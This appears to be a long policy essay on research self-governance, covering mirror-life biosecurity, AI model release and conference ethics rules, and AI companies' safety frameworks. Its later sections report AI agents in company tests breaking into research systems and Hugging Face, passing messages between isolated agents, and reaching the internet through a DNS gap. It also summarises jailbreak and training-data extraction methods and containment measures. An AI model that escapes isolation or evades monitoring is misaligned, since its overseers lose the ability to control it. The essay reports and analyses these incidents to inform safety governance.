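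Companies could also go abroad. Berry thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, while Origin says it will operate only in the United States. Patent owners can restrict some of this work. The Broad Institute, which developed base editing and a related method, bars germline modification in its licences, so a company that used these tools on embryos could be sued. That risk would matter more to a firm with investors than to a clinic in a country where the patents don't apply.

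### Why mirror bacteria might escape immune defences

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. In theory its parts would fit together as well as those of an ordinary bacterium, because all of them would be reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that existing life can't evolve into such an organism, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

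Immune cells detect invaders with receptors shaped to match common bacterial molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits a right hand, and a mirror bacterium's molecules might not fit those receptors. The immunologist Timothy Hand was at first unworried, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that come before antibody production. If immune cells don't detect the bacterium or can't take hold of it, the body may never make enough antibodies.

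Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror ones, and microscopic predators might not recognise them. Most antibiotics would fail for similar reasons. A lack of usable food would limit mirror bacteria to some extent, since much of what bacteria eat is also handed. But some nutrients are symmetrical, so both kinds could use them. If mirror bacteria could live on those, they might spread through soil and water as well as people, animals and crops.

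### Researchers who argued against their own project

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They liked the idea of mirror bacteria, which might manufacture long-lasting drugs. The foundation granted several million dollars to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, and Chinese and German agencies funded related work. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

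Chemists had warned in 1992 about mirror organisms escaping, but few people took the idea seriously until Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at MIT led him back to it. In February 2022, Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. By early 2024, a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala and Glass joined those arguing against work on mirror cells.

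In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that the organisms would not pose extraordinary dangers. *Creating mirror life forms could pose 'extraordinary dangers'* reports that they also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 38 scientists included several former leaders of the effort to build mirror life, among them recipients of the 2019 grant.

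Like the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, these authors had wanted to do the work they were asking others to give up. They also had time, since most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Think Global Health. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that the biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had still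 not declared a moratorium on deliberate attempts to create mirror life, a request he considered uncontroversial.

### Scientists who think the alarm is premature

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others oppose a broad moratorium on early research that might produce useful drugs. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that he has also argued that mirror bacteria would compete poorly against ordinary ones.

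Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* sets out more specific objections from the chemist David Perrin. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and Perrin thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Other critics note that some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both forms and that the immune system can recognise both.

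These are good reasons to doubt the most confident predictions of disaster. But an immune response to a short chain in an experiment doesn't show that the body would respond quickly enough to a growing infection. Drug developers value mirror molecules partly because the immune system often doesn't react to them. And even if doctors had a working antibiotic, they couldn't give it to every wild animal and plant.

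Researchers can investigate much of this without building a mirror bacterium. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, offers grants for testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work. Its early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would be effective. The results could strengthen or weaken the case for a ban, whereas no comparable experiment could show that society had reached a consensus on editing embryos.

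### The mirror ribosome

Almost everyone in the debate accepts work on individual mirror molecules. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, where Glass works, recommends continuing it. The main dispute is over building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in every cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs more efficiently than chemists can. It would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build, since an ordinary bacterial ribosome contains more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA.

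Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between a ribosome in a test tube and an organism that can reproduce. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell. That compromise would be hard to enforce, because anyone with the published method could make the ribosome and put it into a cell.

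Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that regulators shouldn't set the limit just short of disaster, since even a small violation would then be dangerous. His argument supports stopping before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, provided that chemists can make enough mirror protein for medicine without one. WHO thinks improved chemical methods could meet that need. If they can't, a ban on mirror ribosomes would limit the supply of mirror proteins for medicine, and Zhu's position would be stronger.

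### A footnote in federal policy

In July 2026, a US government policy made part of the scientists' request a condition of federal funding. The policy bars funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which, under a footnote to the first outcome on its list, includes the "creation of mirror organisms". The broader penalties for violations also apply, so a university that broke this rule could lose much more than one grant.

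To fall under the policy's ban, research must also be capable of serious harm to society. A scientist who shared Ellington's view might argue that a particular mirror cell would be harmless and therefore exempt. Reviewers would probably reject this, since the footnote would otherwise have little purpose. A mirror ribosome would be harder for them to judge, because it is not an organism and the policy doesn't mention it. A project to make one might need special review if experts saw a non-trivial chance that it would lead to a mirror organism, but Adamala and Zhu would probably disagree about that chance.

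A funding rule suits mirror life better than embryo editing. Building a mirror cell would take years of expensive work by several kinds of specialist, so a few large funders can block most attempts. To edit embryos, He Jiankui needed only a small team, some willing couples and access to a fertility clinic. Funders may lose this power over mirror life, however. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow more people to attempt it.

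### Commercial interest and the cost of one violation

Both norms are clear about the final act, whether that is starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo or creating a mirror cell that can reproduce. The embryo-editing statements were vague about when scientists could go ahead, which helped He Jiankui persuade himself that he qualified. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to build a mirror organism, but left open which earlier steps to avoid.

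Commercial interest is probably a more important difference. Parents might pay for edited embryos, and investors have already backed companies that hope to sell them. No known business plan needs a living mirror bacterium, and firms that make mirror molecules can accept the norm without giving up their products. Companies could still become interested in mirror organisms. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror organisms are completely safe and contained. The federal funding ban would not stop a company that took no federal money.

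A call for a moratorium can fail, even when it is clear and has famous signatories, if the people it addresses have too much to lose. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Jamieson and McNutt note in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* that the call went unheeded. Few of the companies' leaders had signed it, and any company that paused would have risked falling behind the others.

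A norm against mirror life would also have to be far more reliable than one against embryo editing. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, the twins and one born later, and other scientists could still follow the norm afterwards. If the 2024 warning is right, the first mirror bacterium to escape could cause irreversible harm. Think Global Health therefore argues that self-restraint isn't enough and that governments need lasting rules before the technology exists.

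One proposal would ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention. Another would let DNA companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but not anything close to a whole genome. That limit would apply to private buyers as well as scientists with grants. Inspectors would also need a way to find violations. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible method of detecting mirror life that might eventually help, but detecting an organism after its release could be too late to contain it.

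## Impact statements and release decisions in AI research publishing

AI researchers have argued more about what to publish once a system exists than about whether to build it, which is the question biologists have debated about mirror cells. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back its largest language model for nine months. Other developers soon published similar models in full. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to discuss how their work might affect society, but it dropped the requirement after a year. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, went further and rejected papers that lacked an ethics section, but it has now made the section optional.

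### GPT-2 in four stages

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which also enables it to write. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the training data and three larger versions, the biggest with 1.5 billion. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that it feared people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as an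 attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse." This is only weak evidence that its fears were exaggerated, because the company couldn't see how people used the models on their own computers.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how researchers reacted to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and put their version online in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its largest model, to show that a malicious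 group could do the same. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. It published the code, gave the larger model weights to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later.

Like Szilard in 1939, OpenAI could achieve little by delaying publication if others published. It kept tighter control of GPT-3 in 2020 by offering it only through an online service. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave people access to a hosted version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't lose access for reporting unflattering results,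 but no developer seems to have set one up.

### Harms without a patch

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the staged release also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had adopted ideas from that field too readily.

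They argue that publication helps attackers only if they can use the result but could not have produced it themselves. A state with its own AI researchers may gain little, and a petty criminal may not be able to follow the paper, so attackers in between gain most. Releasing code and trained weights also helps less skilled attackers. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good defence exists, and they can get people to adopt it.

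Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and it can reach users automatically. Many harmful uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to change.

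Suppose 100 attacks a month succeed, and publishing a method would raise the number of attempts to 150 while prompting a defence that stops some of them. Publication would reduce successful attacks only if the defence stopped more than a third of the attempts. A patch that protects 90 percent of users would leave 15 successful attacks a month, while a public warning that stops 10 percent of attempts would leave 135.

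A program that detects AI output might provide the missing defence, and a published model can help people build such a detector. But attackers can train their models to evade it. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices might also require someone to monitor private calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, publishing would do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this is more common in AI than in computer security. They also reject the argument that somebody else will publish the same result anyway. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

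Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of openness, including scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. They accepted that these benefits could outweigh the harm, so a researcher could agree with their whole argument and still publish.

### What happened with downloadable models

Image generators have given the argument some support. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum for child sexual abuse material. It judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal in Britain and blamed openly available models in particular. A developer can quickly add a filter to a hosted service, but it cannot recall or update copies that people have downloaded. In this respect, released weights are harder to fix than the software flaws Shevlane and Dafoe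 compared them to.

Downloadable models have also helped people find flaws. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to search for strings of characters that would make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. Many of these strings also worked on closed systems such as ChatGPT. The team told the companies before publishing. The companies could block those particular strings, but the same method could generate more.

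OpenAI returned to releasing language model weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. It first trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it added little to what people could already do with other open models. The test was far more thorough than anything available for GPT-2. But comparing a new model with those already released is a version of the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase in danger can become large without any one release looking irresponsible.

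Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that open models have enabled and prevented, so their net effect is uncertain. The case for withholding a model is strongest when the harm has no easy defence and few others could build the same system, though more groups can usually do so before long.

### Code and impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS had more success when it asked researchers to share more. In 2019 it began asking them to publish the code for accepted papers, but did not require it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. It is unclear how much of this rise the request caused, because there was no comparison group and sharing was already becoming more common. Researchers also benefit from publishing code, since others are more likely to use and cite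 a method that comes with working code, whereas they get no such benefit from withholding a dangerous model.

The next year NeurIPS required a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes how confusing the rules were. The conference told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it could reject papers on ethical grounds. About 9 percent of submissions had no statement, although accepted papers had to add one.

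*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. In 185 papers, or 10 percent, the authors effectively opted out of the statement, which NeurIPS allowed where a discussion of impact did not apply. The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applications papers. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest consisted only of "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

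The 90 percent who did not opt out include many who wrote very little of substance. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt. They found that words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for words related to "negative". Authors had little to gain from telling the people deciding whether to accept their work what harm it might do.

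Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen impact statements. Authors discussed efficiency in 30 percent of them, bias or fairness in 24 percent and privacy in 19 percent. Only 6 percent dealt with effects on the media such as misinformation, the danger that had dominated the argument over GPT-2 a year earlier. Some authors gave detailed examples, such as how their method might affect parole decisions. Others wrote that their work had no negative effects.

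Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on the impact statement and many thought it a burden. In the decision rule from the first section, c was small, but the penalty for a careless statement was close to zero, so most authors wrote something short. The studies measured what authors wrote, and nobody seems to have shown that the requirement changed what they researched or released. Such a change would have been surprising, since most authors wrote the statement after finishing the work.

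### The checklist that replaced the statement

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. In one item, authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces a later version, under which authors should point out any direct path to harmful use. For example, someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes. The checklist also lists possible remedies, such as releasing a model only to approved users.

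NeurIPS still requires the checklist, and its guidelines say that it will reject a paper unread if the checklist is missing. But the NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason for rejection. This avoids punishing authors for honesty, but it also lets them complete the checklist without taking any precautions.

The conference's code of ethics is more demanding. Under the code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and they may not do research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should also give outsiders enough access to examine their work, including code and weights. An author with a dangerous model has to decide whether safeguards or outside access matters more.

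If a reviewer flags a paper, ethics specialists read it and advise the people running the conference. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer specialist to review up to five papers, mainly over two weeks in July. The specialists cannot reject a paper. The programme chairs can, but NeurIPS describes this as rare and limited to gross violations. In past cases, NeurIPS gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

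### Security conferences after the "hypocrite commits"

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, to see whether they would notice. The researchers had not asked permission. IEEE Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the resulting "hypocrite commits" paper for its 2021 meeting. When the maintainers learned more about the university's work in April 2021, they banned its contributions, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

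Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how the four conferences changed in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security began mentioning ethics in its call in 2013, and the other three had followed by 2017. But the first ethics committees appeared only in 2022, at USENIX Security and IEEE Security and Privacy. Nine interviewees mentioned the Minnesota paper as a reason for the growing concern with ethics, and one called it "a catalyst" for changes already under way. The conferences' rapid growth also made it impractical to discuss every paper informally.

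A committee works much like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS. One or two members look at a flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. Technical reviewers can't flag problems they don't notice, so one interviewee suggested that committees also check papers at random.

In 2025 USENIX began requiring an ethics section in every paper submitted to its security conference. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20 percent of papers in the first of that year's two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. According to the chairs' figures, which Doupé (2025) quotes in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, they rejected 350 of 2,385 papers for violating submission policies of any kind, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second.

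If those 245 papers were more than 20 percent of the first round, that round had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second round then had more than 1,160, and the rejection rate fell to about 9 percent or less. Authors apparently learned the rules quickly once a mistake could get their paper rejected. But the chairs were checking whether papers followed the submission rules, so these figures don't show how many studies were unethical.

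The rules have changed again since then:

| Conference | What authors must provide | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, with no separate impact section | Unread if the checklist is missing; on ethical grounds only in extreme cases |
| USENIX Security 2026 | An ethics appendix of up to one page | Possible unread if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No ethics section, though the conference strongly encourages one | Possible on ethical grounds |

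For the 2026 conference, USENIX required authors to analyse in an appendix who might be affected by their research, and to attest that they had considered its ethics. The call for 2027, which already applied to papers submitted in August 2026, drops the appendix but keeps the compulsory section on sharing data and code. USENIX now expects most established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

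Interviews by Hantke and colleagues suggest why the ethics requirement was unpopular. A former chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of the rejections over form. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. Supporters replied that the worst problems came from authors who hadn't realised that ethics applied to their work, and an optional section will probably miss those authors.

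Conferences sometimes reject papers for unethical research, but nobody seems to have published a count. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. Earlier advice could prevent more harm, because a committee can't undo a finished study. Two senior researchers said that a service offering such advice closed for lack of interest.

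### Reporting flaws in AI models

Security researchers who find a flaw in an AI model can sometimes follow the usual disclosure rules for software. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

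Those rules work less well for other flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so telling one developer leaves the others exposed. Finding one usually means breaking the terms of service, and the company can close the researcher's account for that. In March 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety research. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal behind the letter.

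*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a fuller system. Researchers would fill in a standard report, and developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and promise not to punish the people who sent them. A central body would pass each report to every company affected, a role CERT has played for software since 1988.

By late 2025 the largest developers accepted outside reports, but on different terms. Anthropic paid up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards across a wide range of dangerous questions. OpenAI offered the same amount for a similar attack on its biological safeguards, but researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google's AI programme paid up to $30,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which it asked people to report through the product's feedback button. These programmes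 gave researchers money and some legal protection, but invitation-only schemes and confidentiality agreements let the companies control who tested their systems and what became public.

NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. This works when the owner has a good procedure. If the procedure doesn't cover the flaw or forbids publication, the author needs a disclosure deadline that doesn't depend on the owner, like the one Project Zero set for software.

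### Research that no conference judges

AI researchers commonly post papers publicly as preprints before any conference has reviewed them. NeurIPS allows this, and USENIX lets authors discuss their work and disclose flaws during review. If a conference later rejects a paper as dangerous, the information is already public. Some conferences have accepted controversial papers and printed a warning on the first page, but Hantke and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the preprint often circulates without the warning.

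Ashurst and colleagues found that 39 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry. But a company chooses which work to submit, and it can sell a model without publishing a paper about it.

When OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in 2020, it had to include an impact statement. In March 2023 it described GPT-4 in a technical report on its own website. The report discussed GPT-4's risks at length but gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Conference reviewers could have asked for more detail before accepting the report, but OpenAI didn't need their approval. Leading developers now describe their most capable models mainly in such reports, and the main written limits on what they release are their own safety frameworks.

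## Safety frameworks and risk reports at AI companies

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and at least eleven other companies have followed. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI twice paused training after its models got past the barriers around them. Meanwhile, California and the European Union were turning parts of the voluntary policies into legal requirements.

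### From principles to thresholds

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. Signing required nothing specific of a company, because the principles set no test that it could fail. Blue and Hogan complain that many are vague or inconsistent. The first, for example, calls for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence, though intelligence can be beneficial without being directed and can do harm even when controlled. In the 1970s biologists stopped their experiments before meeting to write rules, whereas the institute called for a pause in AI training in 2023, six years after the principles.

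METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under such a framework, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, borrowed graded containment from biology, with stricter "AI safety levels" for more capable models. The UK government recommended a similar approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* and said that companies should be ready to pause development or release if their safeguards were not in place. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025).

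At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for the other eight.

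| What the company has published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia |
| Something narrower | 2: IBM and Samsung |
| No framework | 6: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI |

So about 60 percent of the signatories had done what they promised, and the others faced no penalty. These lists seem to date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a newer count, though new laws have probably raised the number. The figure also counts only published frameworks, which may reveal little about what companies do, just as the PLOS ONE trial in the first section showed that completed forms can reveal little about what people do.

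### How one threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model, because the model could do damage while it is still inside the company. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to use. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

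In August 2026 OpenAI announced early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. After more tests, the company confirmed the rating on 1 September, its first at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company began monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before most staff could use it.

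OpenAI released Astra within days. By 11 September, demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Reaching the highest threshold had changed how OpenAI handled the model but didn't prevent its release.

This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards, not a ban. The framework's weakness is that it calls for risks to be reduced "sufficiently" and lets OpenAI's leaders, who also benefit from the release, decide whether they have done so. By contrast, when NIH required in 1976 that no more than one in 100 million cells of a weakened bacterium survive outside the laboratory, anyone with the strain could check. Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI's leaders to adjust its requirements if a rival releases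 a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy, five of them from 2026. Under the original, Anthropic would have paused training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and presented some of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

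In Granovetter's model, such a change can keep every company from pausing. Suppose one company would pause on its own, a second would pause once one other had, a third once two others had, and a fourth once three others had. The first company pauses and the rest follow. If the first decides to wait for one other, nobody pauses, although the other three have not changed their minds. Anthropic's argument is strong if no rival would ever have followed, since pausing alone would then hurt the company a great deal and prevent little harm. But companies don't know their rivals' thresholds, and they are unlikely to find out unless one of them is willing to pause first.

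In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center's *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

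The signers have nothing they can directly withhold from Anthropic. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so their statement could have influenced investors as well as researchers deciding where to work. The statement is better evidence about Anthropic's reputation than about its conduct. Dropping the promise made a future pause less likely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had become less careful with its existing models.

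### OpenAI after its models broke out

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that staff had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, and used the files to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also reached the internet through this service. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The company later called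 the episode a "warning shot".

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned training run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it began rewriting its safety rules.

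The new barriers failed a month later. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, treats the second escape as evidence that the earlier improvements were insufficient.

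OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for three stages of a model's life, with a safety review between stages. The table is based on the summary by 日本時事新聞. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
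| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Anyone | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on isolating models during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But in September, OpenAI seems to have been slow to decide to stop, so its other change, an automatic halt when monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, is probably more useful.

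OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can appear at each stage of AI development and are hard to predict.

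These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop alone, even though doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI was also protecting itself, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits or harsher regulation. Under the decision rule from the first section, the July incident raised the expected loss from carrying on. One pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, so they don't show whether OpenAI would give up a large lead to prevent a danger that fell mainly on other people.

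### What outsiders can check

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that people did not intend) was low. In October METR published a critique, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

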